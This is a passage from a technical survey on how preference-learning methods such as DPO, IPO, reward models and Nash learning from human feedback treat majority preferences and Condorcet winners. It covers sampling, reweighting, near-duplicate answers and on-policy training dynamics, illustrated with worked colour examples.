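Ge and colleagues also prove that majority labels restore the majority order whenever some linear reward can express it. The theorem requires a loss that never decreases as a mistake gets bigger, a condition that DPO's loss meets but IPO's squared loss does not. Often no linear reward can express the order. In an example from Nasipuri and colleagues, three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings, and neither puts the middle answer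 first. If that answer is the Condorcet winner, no choice of sampler, pair weights or labels can make a linear reward rank it first.

They propose adding a small correction, called slack, to each answer's score, using the smallest total correction that satisfies the majority constraints. The corrected scores always put a Condorcet winner first. But like AuxDPO's extra numbers, the corrections exist only for answers in the training data, so a second version also penalises the linear part for every comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of human deliberation, its linear reward violated 16 percent fewer unanimous or majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

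More flexible reward models also fail, but only with more answers. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend the counterexample to polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, using 8 answers for degree two and 14 for degree three. Small neural networks can also reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the model's capacity to fit comparisons as limited, with common kinds of comparison, and comparisons between very different answers, using the largest share. Balancing the comparisons protects unanimous preferences under linear rewards, but not majority preferences. Whether reweighting can do better is a separate question.

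A model's features also determine which answers it can tell apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that answers with the same features must get the same score, and that training fits the average of their preferences. If a model could not distinguish Blue from Green, Red would score higher than both unless Red–Blue comparisons outnumbered Red–Green ones by more than five to one. Richer features would separate Blue and Green, but they can also expose cycles that no set of scores can fit. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

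## Can data be sampled or reweighted so that the Condorcet winner comes out on top?

Engineers who already know a group's preferences can always find a sampling distribution that puts the group's Condorcet winner on top. Chen and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 5, using a sampler that almost always draws the winner.

### Sampling mostly the winner

If the sampler drew only the Condorcet winner, c, each answer's weighted win rate would be its win rate against c, which is exactly 1/2 for c itself and below 1/2 for every other answer. Adding a small amount of uniform sampling lets the sampler draw the other answers too. This changes the win rates only slightly, so c's strict lead keeps it on top.

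An earlier bound shows how large the winner's share of the draws must be. If c beats every rival with at least 1/2 + m, it is sure to rank above j when m > t/2, where t is the share of draws that go to answers other than c and j. Since t is always smaller than 1 − μ_c, c ranks top whenever

μ_c ≥ 1 − 2m.

For the five annotators, m is 0.1, so drawing Blue 80 percent of the time is enough for it to rank first. The bound is tight. If the sampler draws Blue 79 percent of the time, Green 20.5 percent and Red 0.5 percent, Green exceeds its 20 percent limit and Red ranks first. A winner preferred 55 percent of the time over each rival needs 90 percent of the draws to guarantee that it ranks first, and one preferred 51 percent of the time needs 98 percent.

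A Condorcet winner can also rank first with a much smaller share of the samples. The skewed sampler in the earlier examples draws Blue only 40 percent of the time, and Blue still comes first. Blue would come first even if the sampler drew Red almost every time, because no answer does better against Red than Blue does. Concentrating the samples on the winner, however, works for every preference matrix.

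Sampling mostly Blue produces many useless pairs. With 80 percent Blue and 10 percent each of Red and Green, 66 percent of the pairs contain two identical answers. Engineers can discard those before paying for labels, so the waste is in generated text, which costs little. Blue also gains only a small lead. At β = 3 with a uniform reference, IPO gives Blue 40 percent, Red 34 and Green 26. Blue's weighted win rate can never exceed Red's by more than 0.1, so at this β no sampler can make Blue more than e^0.3, or 1.35, times as probable as Red.

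Engineers who choose pairs directly don't need to meet the 1 − 2m threshold. If every comparison is between c and one of its rivals, each rival has only one opponent. IPO then sets c's lead over j to β(P_cj − 1/2), and DPO sets it to β log(P_cj / P_jc). Both leads are positive however narrow c's majority is. The concentrated sampler approaches this schedule as μ_c approaches 1, because the share of useful comparisons that don't include c goes to zero.

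### Smith sets and complete orders

The second half of Theorem 5 covers groups that have no Condorcet winner. For any preference matrix, there is a μ under which every member of the Smith set ranks above every answer outside it.

Concentrating samples on a single member of the Smith set can make an outsider score higher than another member. Suppose an outsider gets 49 percent against each answer in the three-answer cycle from Liu and colleagues, whose majorities are 51, 51 and 54 percent. If the sampler draws almost only the third answer as the opponent, which beats the first with 54 percent, the outsider scores 0.49 and the first answer scores about 0.46.

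The proof therefore needs a mixture of members that no member loses to on average. Suppose one player picks a mixture μ of the members, an opponent then picks a single member i, and the first player receives i's win rate against μ, minus 1/2. Because (P_ij − 1/2) = −(P_ji − 1/2), the game is symmetric and its value is zero. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the first player then has a mixture against which every member has a win rate of at least 1/2. Every outsider loses to each member, so its win rate against the mixture is below 1/2. Adding a little uniform sampling again gives every answer a positive probability without changing the result.

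In the example, the mixture is 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. Each member of the cycle scores exactly 0.5 against it, and the outsider scores 0.49.

The 1 − 2m bound also holds here. Suppose that every member beats every outsider with probability at least 1/2 + m, and that a share ε of the draws goes to other answers in any proportions. The mixture gives a member a lead of at least (1 − ε)m over an outsider. The other draws can reduce this lead by at most ε(1/2 − m), because no outsider does better than a member by more than 1/2 − m against any single answer. The remaining lead is at least m − ε/2, so the member stays ahead if ε < 2m.

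Preserving a complete order is harder. Chen and colleagues show (Proposition 6, part 2) that for some transitive preferences, no μ gives the right order from top to bottom. The following matrix is an example.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer 1** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Answer 2** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **Answer 3** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Answer 4** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

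Each answer beats all the answers below it, so the majority order is 1, 2, 3, 4. Five annotators with the rankings 1234, 1234, 1243, 2341 and 4213 produce exactly these shares. Subtracting row 2 from row 1 gives 0.1, 0.1, −0.2, −0.2, so answer 1 ranks above answer 2 only if

μ_1 + μ_2 > 2(μ_3 + μ_4).

Subtracting row 4 from row 3 gives −0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1, so answer 3 ranks above answer 4 only if

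μ_3 + μ_4 > 2(μ_1 + μ_2).

Together these conditions would require μ_1 + μ_2 to be more than four times itself, which is impossible. Sampling answer 1 with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.1 each gives the ranking 1, 2, 4, 3. Giving answer 4 the 0.7 instead produces 2, 1, 3, 4, and uniform sampling misorders both answers 1 and 2 and answers 3 and 4. Any sampling that puts this group's Condorcet winner on top therefore gets the order of answers 3 and 4 wrong.

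### Finding the winner first

Choosing μ as in Theorem 5 requires knowing P, which is what engineers are sampling to learn about. Chen and colleagues argue that the required samplers are at least reasonable, because they favour answers that people prefer, and human users and well-trained models plausibly produce better answers more often. Where that is not enough, they suggest estimating P from comparisons, for instance with dueling bandits, and leave the details to future work.

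Dueling bandit algorithms choose which pair to compare next based on the results so far. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) describes one that needs no assumption about the order of the losing answers. It starts with one answer as champion and groups the others into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on. Each block holds a knockout tournament, and its winner then meets the current champion. Each match repeats the same comparison until one answer's share of wins differs from 1/2 by more than a margin that shrinks as results accumulate. N answers need N − 1 matches, compared with N(N − 1)/2 if every pair is tested. The Condorcet winner ends as champion as long as its own matches identify the better answer correctly, even if preferences among the other answers form cycles.

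Most of the cost is in the matches. The expected number of comparisons is at most proportional to

(N/Δ²) [log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ)],

where δ is the accepted chance of error and Δ is the smallest majority, measured from 1/2, between any two answers. Wang and Ding also prove that no method can do better than (N/Δ²) log(1/δ) in the worst case. With their margin and a 5 percent error rate, a match in which the observed share stays at 60 percent ends after about 860 comparisons. The test is this cautious because it doesn't know the size of the majority in advance and has to remain valid whenever it stops.

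*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows that comparing losing answers with each other can reduce the total number of comparisons needed. Confirming the winner through its own matches takes about log(1/δ) Σ_j 1/Δ_j² comparisons, where Δ_j is its majority over j, again measured from 1/2. An algorithm can also rule out each loser by finding an answer that beats it clearly. Green loses to Blue by 0.1 and to Red by 0.5, so by this formula ruling Green out takes 1/25 as many comparisons against Red as against Blue. But the algorithm first has to discover that Red beats Green clearly, and with three answers this search uses more comparisons than it saves. The method saves comparisons when there are many answers and the winner's majorities are small.

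For a language model, the engineers would have to collect new labels for every prompt. To be 95 percent sure that Blue wins both of its majority votes, they would need about 90 annotators per pair, or 270 labels for one prompt with three answers. If Blue's majorities were 55 percent instead of 60, they would need roughly four times as many. MultiPref, a well-annotated dataset, has about eight labels per prompt. Engineers with 270 labels could instead train on majority labels, which under independent sampling put the Condorcet winner first at the optimum for any μ.

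There may also be no Condorcet winner, in which case bandit methods that assume one may never reach a decision. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, note that such cases arise regularly when people compare search-engine rankers and can become much more common as the number of options grows. Their algorithms instead look for an answer that the Copeland rule ranks first. Such an answer always exists, and it is the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

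### Reweighting labels already collected

Importance weighting changes the effective sampler without collecting new data. If the pairs came from μ, multiplying the loss on each pair (i, j) by ν_i ν_j / (μ_i μ_j) gives, on average, the loss for a sampler ν. If the pairs followed some other schedule, the denominator becomes the observed frequency of the pair. Importance weighting can therefore correct for the uneven schedules that broke the earlier guarantees, but it can't help with pairs that nobody compared.

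Reweighting the data to match uniform sampling removes the sampler's bias, but it can also move the Condorcet winner out of first place. Uniform sampling gives the plain Borda ranking, which puts Red first, whereas the skewed sampler puts Blue, the Condorcet winner, first. The skewed sampler produces four times as many Red–Blue comparisons as Red–Green ones, and five times as many as Blue–Green ones. Weighting Red–Blue comparisons by 1, Red–Green by 4 and Blue–Green by 5 would make the three pairs count equally and put Red first.

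The same correction helps for other groups. In the four-answer example from Liu and colleagues, the Condorcet winner ranks second when the sampler draws the first answer 70 percent of the time, and first after reweighting to uniform. Whether uniform weights help or hurt depends on P, so the circularity remains.

Weighting also adds noise, because a few labels on rare pairs get large weights. A common way to measure this effect is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. With weights of 1, 4 and 5 on the skewed data, 1,000 useful labels carry about as much information as 620 equally weighted ones.

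Some weights put the Condorcet winner first. If every colour pair has the same number of comparisons, weighting Red–Blue labels more than twice as heavily as the others puts Blue first. But an engineer would need to know which pair to emphasise, and in a larger set of answers that again means finding the winner.

### Near-duplicates

Counting paraphrases of one answer as separate answers changes the sampling unintentionally. Suppose the candidates are four paraphrases of Blue, one Red and one Green, and the sampler draws all six equally often. Green's share is one in six, below the 20 percent threshold. Each Blue paraphrase has a win rate of 0.533, Red has 0.517 and Green 0.350, so Blue ranks top although no one's preferences have changed. With three paraphrases of Blue instead of four, Red and Blue tie.

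Copying Red therefore moves it out of first place, and four paraphrases of Red would have the same effect because they also reduce Green's share to one in six.

None of the Blue paraphrases is a Condorcet winner, because each ties with the others. Together they make up the Smith set. Near-ties like these are the worst case for dueling bandits, because the number of comparisons they need grows with 1/Δ². The engineers would have to merge the paraphrases before running a dueling bandit.

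Voting theorists have studied how near-duplicate candidates can change a result since Tideman introduced independence of clones in 1987. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapt the idea to reward models in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They require that adding an answer very close to an existing one barely change any score, and they prove that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting with a penalty on large scores does not meet this requirement. They fix this by weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate answer. The method treats answers as points, which for text could come from an embedding model that turns a passage into a list of numbers.

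The paper's illustration places three answers at corners of a unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and gives the original and its copy a combined weight of 0.42. The objective multiplies the loss on each pair by both answers' weights, and each answer's penalty by its own weight. Weighting the penalty this way is the correction described earlier that keeps the ranking tied to win rates. By Corollary 4.3, the scores rank answers exactly by weighted win rate.

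The method is therefore another weighted Borda count, with μ set by the geometry of the answers. It makes the ranking stable but doesn't ensure that a Condorcet winner ranks first. If Red, Green and Blue were at those three corners, in that order, Green's weight would be 0.25 before the copy and 0.24 after it, and Red would rank first both times. Blue would rank first only if Green's region covered less than a fifth of the square.

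Procaccia and colleagues tested the idea on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the ordinary method, adding near-copies to the data changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art, while the weighted method's averages stayed roughly the same. The test measured stability, and they say it does not show how common harmful clones are in practice. Halpern and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding, distance measure and space, so someone must still decide when two answers count as close.

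### Balanced comparisons when answers share parameters

Reweighting might also repair the failures that come from a restricted reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy study this for linear rewards, where each comparison corresponds to the difference between two answers' feature vectors. They prove that if these differences are spread uniformly over all directions and have equal length, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, provided that at least two annotators weigh the features differently. Uniform directions are not enough when the lengths vary.

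Majority preferences can still fail in this ideal setting. For the Bradley–Terry loss a short calculation shows why. Let annotator i prefer whatever scores higher along a unit vector v_i, and let x be a random direction. With z = θ·x for the fitted weights θ, the loss on a comparison is log(1 + e^(−z)) if the annotator prefers x and log(1 + e^z) if not. Since

log(1 + e^(−z)) = log(2 cosh(z/2)) − z/2,

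the two cases share the cosh term and differ only in the sign of z/2. Averaged over all directions, the cosh term depends only on the length of θ, and the other term is a negative constant times θ·v_i, because everything perpendicular to v_i cancels. Adding up the annotators, the loss is lowest when θ points along the sum of their vectors.

The fitted reward follows the average annotator. Suppose three of five annotators care only about a first feature and two only about a second, so the fitted weights are in the ratio 3 to 2. If answer b is one unit better than a on the first feature and two units worse on the second, three of the five prefer b, but the reward difference is proportional to 3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1, so the reward model ranks a first. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the reward model can contradict the majority in this way for every loss in a broad class of strictly convex losses.

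In the original abstract of their ICLR paper, Hollender and Kraiczy claimed that uniform coverage recovers "the axiomatic guarantees" in general. In the November 2026 version, they limit the positive result to unanimity. They recommend checking whether a dataset's comparison directions are balanced, equalising their lengths in the loss, and reweighting or adding data where coverage is thin. They have not yet proved how well reweighting works on finite datasets.

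### Replacing the fixed opponent

All of these methods score an answer by its win rate against a fixed mixture. An alternative is the maximal lottery, also called the von Neumann winner, which is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average. When a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery gives it probability one, as *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes. For the five annotators, it always selects Blue. It doesn't require choosing μ, because it is defined against every possible opponent.

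Practical training adds a penalty for leaving the reference policy. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) proves that this regularisation improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, while the Borda rule behind standard training still fails key axioms. The Borda result fits the derivations above, where the strength of the penalty does not change the ranking by gain.

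A better set of axioms doesn't necessarily include the Condorcet criterion. *Context-dependent agent evaluation* lists properties that Korkmaz established for the version with a KL penalty. They include a modified form of respect for unanimity and approximate resistance to strategic voting, but not Condorcet consistency. The colour example shows that Condorcet consistency can fail. With the penalty, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref,i · exp(β (Pπ)_i), so the model's own answers replace the fixed sample. At β = 1 with a uniform reference, Green gets 27 percent, which is above the 20 percent threshold, and Red gains more than Blue.

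## What happens when the model's own answers are the samples?

In on-policy training, the model being trained supplies the answers, so μ and every answer's weighted win rate change with the policy. The formulas for a fixed μ still apply within each round, but the final ranking depends on the policy that repeated rounds approach. For IPO, that policy is the solution of a two-player game that includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Without that penalty, the solution is always the Condorcet winner.

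### The best policy against the worst sampler

Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the game in 2023 under the name Nash learning from human feedback. The method doesn't fix μ in advance. It looks for the policy that does best against whichever μ is worst for it:

max over π, min over μ, of Σ_i Σ_j π_i μ_j P_ij.

The sum is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers an answer drawn from π to an answer drawn from μ. No policy π can guarantee more than 1/2, because μ can be the same policy, and any policy scores exactly 1/2 against itself.

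Suppose that c is a Condorcet winner. A policy that gives only c scores Σ_j μ_j P_cj, which is at least 1/2 for every μ, so it achieves the best possible guarantee. Any other policy gives some probability to other answers. Against an opponent who gives only c, that policy scores

π_c/2 + Σ_{i≠c} π_i P_ic,

which is below 1/2 because every P_ic in the sum is below 1/2. Giving only c is therefore the unique solution, however small c's majorities are.

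For the five annotators, Red has the highest win rate against a uniform sampler, 0.633, but its win rate drops to 0.4 against a sampler that gives only Blue. Green's win rate against Red is 0. Blue's lowest win rate is 0.5, against itself.

This solution is the maximal lottery from the previous section. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Kreweras in the 1960s and credit Fishburn with developing it systematically in 1984. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the Nash learning solution is the maximal lottery if an annotator who sees no difference between two answers counts as half a vote for each. In practice annotators often have to choose one, but the result still holds if indifferent annotators pick at random. It would not hold if they habitually picked the first answer shown, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend randomising the order.

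When the list of possible answers is short, a linear program can find the lottery. A language model has too many possible answers for that, so engineers use self-play instead. Because the game is symmetric, one model can supply the answers for both sides, and each update improves the policy against answers from its own recent versions. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), introduced by Swamy and colleagues in 2024, is one such method.

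Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested it on the colours. For each of 2,048 labels, they drew two colours uniformly and asked a random member of a population split like the five annotators which one they preferred. They then trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with each method. The standard method, which uses a reward model and the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, gave Red almost all the probability. SPO gave almost all of it to Blue. When they removed Green from the options, both methods chose Blue. On a three-way cycle, SPO gave each colour about a third, while PPO converged on a single colour, Green in the run they report.

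### Cycles, Smith sets and other payoffs

Liu and colleagues prove that as the penalty for leaving the reference policy shrinks to zero, Nash learning leads the model to give only the Condorcet winner, if there is one. If there is none, and no two answers are exactly tied, the model mixes at least three answers.

The policy scores at least 1/2 against every answer, so no answer scores above 1/2 against it. Its average score against itself is also 1/2, so every answer it uses must score exactly 1/2. It can't use just one answer, because some other answer would beat that one, or just two, because the stronger one would score above 1/2 against the mixture. It therefore needs at least three.

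No solution gives any probability to answers outside the Smith set. Suppose one did, and let the opponent play the same policy restricted to the Smith set, or any member of the set if the policy gives the set no probability. The policy's answers inside the set would average 1/2 against that opponent and those outside would score less, so the policy would score below the 1/2 that a solution guarantees.

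This guarantees only that the policy excludes answers outside the Smith set, and the policy may also exclude some members. Take the three-answer cycle from Liu and colleagues, whose equilibrium mixture is 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. Add an answer that gets 49 percent against the first two and 51 percent against the third. It belongs to the Smith set because it beats a member of the cycle. But it scores only 0.493 against the mixture, so the mixture does not change and the new answer gets zero probability. Chen and colleagues point out that their result for IPO, with a μ chosen to suit the matrix, is stronger here because it ranks every member of the Smith set above every outsider.

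The later work asks how much these results depend on using P itself as the payoff. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace P_ij with Ψ(P_ij) for an arbitrary function Ψ, assuming no ties. The game picks the Condorcet winner in every case exactly when

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

The proof for the original game, with Ψ(1/2) in place of 1/2, shows that this is enough. The second part is necessary because, if some losing share had a payoff at least as high as a tie's, a policy that always gave the loser could guarantee as high a payoff as one that always gave the winner.

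For continuous Ψ, staying inside the Smith set also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), which makes the game symmetric. Log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), meet both conditions as long as no pair is unanimous. DPO and reward models also work on the log-odds scale, so the scale does not explain why they can put Red first instead of Blue. They can do so because Bradley–Terry fitting compares every answer with a fixed mixture of opponents, while the game lets the opponent change.

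Shi and colleagues call the result a sign of robustness, because a learned preference model only needs to get the majority right for each pair. If the model estimates Blue's share against Red at 51 percent when it is really 60, the solution is still Blue. But if the estimate falls slightly further, to 49 percent, Red becomes the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* about two nearly tied answers, where the one with the barest majority gets all the probability. Changing the payoff would not easily fix this, since Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth, learnable payoff can guarantee that the policy matches a chosen distribution.

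Near-duplicates cause a milder version of this sensitivity. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies do not disturb the lottery, but close copies can. If 51 percent of annotators prefer a light rewording of Blue to Blue, and the rewording also beats Red and Green, all the probability moves to the rewording.

### On-policy IPO solves a penalised version of the game

IPO's objective is Σ_i π_i (Pμ)_i − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_ref). Suppose that μ is the policy itself. If the optimiser treated both copies of π as variable, the first term would always equal 1/2, and training would only pull the model back to the reference. On-policy training avoids this because each update treats the sampled answers as given. The model moves towards the best reply to its current self, and it stops moving when

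π_i ∝ π_ref,i · exp(β (Pπ)_i).

This is the equilibrium condition for a game in which both players pay a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

max over π, min over μ, of Σ_i Σ_j π_i μ_j P_ij − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1/β) KL(μ ‖ π_ref).

For any μ, the best π is the IPO policy. The opponent's problem has the same form, because lowering π's win rate raises its own. When both players use the policy above, neither can improve. The penalties make the objective strictly concave in π and strictly convex in μ, so this equilibrium is unique. On-policy IPO therefore has exactly one fixed point for each β, though training may not reach it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello et al., 2024) established the link between online IPO and Nash learning.

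The equilibrium gives a limit on how much the penalty can cost a Condorcet winner. At equilibrium the objective equals 1/2, and an opponent who switches to giving only c cannot push it lower. Suppose that c beats every rival with at least 1/2 + m. Writing out the inequality and dropping a term that only helps gives

1 − π_c ≤ log(1/π_ref,c) / (βm).

As β grows, the right side goes to zero, so the Condorcet winner's probability approaches one for any reference policy that gives it nonzero probability. For the colours with a uniform reference, m is 0.1 and log 3 is about 1.10, so the bound guarantees Blue more than half of the probability once β exceeds 22.

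### How the penalty can cost Blue first place

At ordinary values of β, the penalty keeps Green among the model's answers. As with fixed samplers, Blue ranks above Red exactly when Green makes up less than 20 percent of the draws. On-policy, that share is the model's probability of answering Green.

With a uniform reference, Red and Blue tie when Green has 20 percent and each of the others has 40. Red's weighted win rate is then 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3 above Green's. The equilibrium condition requires the ratio of their probabilities, which is 2, to equal e^(0.3β), so

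β = ln 2 / 0.3 ≈ 2.31.

A tie is possible only at this value. Green falls from one-third at β = 0 towards zero as β grows, so Red ranks first when β is below 2.31 and Blue ranks first when it is above.

| β | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| 2.31 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 41% | 17% | 42% |
| 10 | 31% | 5% | 64% |
| 30 | 6% | 2% | 92% |

A larger β only extended Red's lead under a fixed uniform sampler, but on-policy it removes Green from the sample, along with the comparisons that favoured Red.

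DPO follows the same pattern at smaller values of β. At the tie, its optimality condition puts Red and Blue ln 4 above Green, so the ratio of 2 equals e^(β ln 4), which gives β = 0.5. At β = 1, solving the condition numerically gives Blue 48 percent, Red 40 percent and Green 12 percent.

The reference policy also changes the threshold. With the earlier reference of 60 percent Red, 30 percent Green and 10 percent Blue, Blue gains the most once β exceeds about 1.22. It becomes the most probable answer only at a β of about 18, because Red starts out six times as probable. That is still half the β that the fixed, skewed sampler required.

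Many training pipelines mix fresh answers with older ones. Calandriello and colleagues' method, IPO-MD, mixes the current model's answers with answers from the reference policy. Let λ be the share of samples that come from the current model, and suppose that the rest are uniform over the three colours. Green's share of the draws is then

λπ_Green + (1 − λ)/3.

For Blue to rank top, Green's share of the draws must be below 0.2. If λ is 0.4 or less, the uniform part alone contributes at least 0.2, and the model always gives Green some probability, so Blue can never rank top, however large β is. The same is true of DPO. For larger λ, the condition for a tie gives the threshold as before. Red's and Blue's shares of the draws are still 0.4 each, so Red's win rate is still 0.3 above Green's, but Green's probability in the policy has to be lower.

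| On-policy share (λ) | Green's probability at the tie | β needed for Blue to rank top |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | above 2.31 |
| 80% | 16.7% | above 3.05 |
| 60% | 11.1% | above 4.62 |
| 50% | 6.7% | above 6.49 |
| 40% or less | none | no value is enough |

Engineers often add off-policy data for variety. In this example, the added data hurts the majority's favourite because it keeps including comparisons with an answer that hardly anyone wants.

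### Repeated rounds

Chen and colleagues study what happens when a company trains a model, collects comparisons of its answers, and trains again. In their model of this process, each round's policy is

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α) · exp(β Pμ_t), with μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0.

Here π_0 is a fixed source of off-policy answers. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the reference policy follows the latest model. At α = 0 the reference never changes, and at α = 1 each round starts from the previous round's model.

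If the process settles and α is below 1, setting π_{t+1} = π_t gives

π_i ∝ π_ref,i · exp((β/(1 − α)) (Pμ)_i).

Refreshing the reference has the same effect on the resting point as increasing β. At α = 0.5 it is equivalent to doubling β, so with fully on-policy samples Blue needs a β of only 1.16.

Their Theorem 13 gives a condition under which the process does settle, from any starting policy:

α + (βλ/2) ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1.

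In this formula, P − 1/2 is the preference matrix with one half subtracted from every entry, and the double bars denote the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The proof tracks the distance between two different starting policies over one round, measured in centred log-probabilities. The reference term multiplies that distance by α. The sampling term adds at most βλ/2 times the stretch factor to this multiplier, because converting log-probabilities into probabilities at least halves distances. If the total multiplier is below one, the policies get closer every round and must converge to the same point.

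For the five annotators, the stretch is √(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.52. With fully on-policy samples, the process must therefore settle when β/(1 − α) is below 3.85. When this ratio is between 2.31 and 3.85, the process settles with Blue ranked first.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At β = 10 with a fixed reference and a uniform start, the first round gives Red 65 percent, the second gives Blue 70 percent, and later rounds settle at the values in the first table. Stopping after one round would therefore produce a model that favours Red. When P is unknown, one can use the largest possible stretch, which is (K − 1)/2 for K answers. With 20 answers, a fixed reference and on-policy samples, this bound guarantees convergence only for β below about 0.21.

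At α = 1 nothing keeps the model near the original reference, and each round's differences in win rate add to those before. For the five annotators with uniform off-policy samples, which answer wins depends only on λ, not on β. Red gains on Green in every round, so Green's probability goes to zero and its share of the draws falls to (1 − λ)/3. If λ is above 0.4, that share is below 20 percent, and Blue eventually gains on Red in every round until it has nearly all the probability. If λ is below 0.4, Red gains on Blue in every round, and the model ends up giving only Red. If Blue's majority over Red were 70 percent and the other shares stayed the same, Blue would win at any λ above zero.

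With the five annotators' actual preferences, Blue can take many rounds to win even with fully on-policy samples. At β = 1 from a uniform start, Blue trails Red for six rounds, passes it in the seventh, and needs about 55 rounds to reach 99 percent.

### Oscillation and concentration

If preferences form a cycle, the process may never settle. In the three-annotator example, Red beats Green, Green beats Blue and Blue beats Red. A model that gives Red slightly too often produces more comparisons against Red, and Blue does best in those. The next round makes Blue more frequent, which gives Green an advantage, and so on around the cycle.

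Whether these swings die out depends on their size. Proposition 12 in Chen and colleagues covers a cycle in which each answer beats the next with share 1/2 + a, with a uniform reference and uniform off-policy samples. The uniform policy is a resting point, but policies near it spiral away when

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

In each round, the reference term keeps a fraction α of any small departure from the uniform policy, and the sampling term adds a copy of the departure rotated by 90 degrees and multiplied by aβλ/√3. These two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the departure's size is multiplied by √(α² + a²β²λ²/3), the square root of the left side.

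With three annotators, a is 1/6. If the samples are fully on-policy, oscillation begins at a β of about 10.4 when the reference is fixed and about 4.5 when α is 0.9. At α = 1, any positive β causes oscillation. When the model oscillates, its top-ranked answer depends on the round in which training stops. This case has no Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery is the equal mixture of the answers, and a model that keeps oscillating around that mixture never converges to it.

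When preferences are strongly transitive, the order of the answers is safe and the danger is concentration. Theorem 14 assumes slightly more, namely that each answer does strictly better than the next one in the order against at least one opponent. At a resting point, the log-ratio between neighbouring answers is β/(1 − α) times the difference in their win rates, plus whatever the reference contributes. It therefore grows without limit as β/(1 − α) does. For α and λ below 1, the theorem states that after enough rounds the top answer has probability at least

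1 − 1/(exp(βλδ/(2(1 − α))) − 1),

where δ is (1 − λ) times the smallest gap in win rate between neighbouring answers against π_0. At α = 1 the top answer's probability goes to one.

In the altered colour example, Blue beats Red, Red beats Green and Blue beats Green, each 60 percent of the time. If half the samples are on-policy and the rest are uniform, the theorem guarantees Blue a probability of 99 percent once β/(1 − α) reaches about 550. Solving for the resting point directly shows that about 57 is enough, so the theorem's bound is loose here.

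Chen and colleagues call this collapse and present it as a failure. By the standard of respecting the Condorcet winner, it is the strongest success possible, since the model gives almost no other answer. Both descriptions fit the altered example, where three of the five annotators get their first choice and the two who prefer Red almost never see it.

The paper also lists more on-policy sampling as a cause of concentration, but the evidence for that is weaker. Because δ contains the factor 1 − λ, the exponent in the theorem is largest at λ = 1/2 and shrinks again as sampling becomes fully on-policy. In the paper's appendix, a larger λ slightly raised the final entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability.

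They prove similar results for DPO. On the symmetric cycle, the uniform policy stops attracting nearby policies once α² + 16a²β²λ²/3 reaches 1, which is the IPO condition with 4β in place of β. For the three annotators with a fixed reference, that lowers the threshold from 10.4 to 2.6. Under strong transitivity, DPO also concentrates on the top answer, but its convergence guarantee is much weaker than IPO's. With three answers, half the samples on-policy and the rest uniform, the guarantee requires a β below 0.014 even in the best case, so it has little bearing on the settings engineers would use.

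### The HelpSteer experiment

To see whether these patterns appear outside constructed examples, Chen and colleagues ran the process on matrices built from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset. It contains 35,331 answers, with separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They kept prompts with at least four answers and chose four answers at random from each, which gave 7,497 cases.

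HelpSteer has no direct comparisons, so the preference shares had to be constructed from its ratings. For each pair of answers, one of the five attributes was picked at random, and P_ij was set to σ(s_i − s_j), where s_i and s_j are the two answers' scores on that attribute. One pair might therefore be compared on correctness and the next on verbosity, so cycles can arise. The ratings are real, but this way of combining them is artificial, and the resulting preferences may not be those of any group of annotators.

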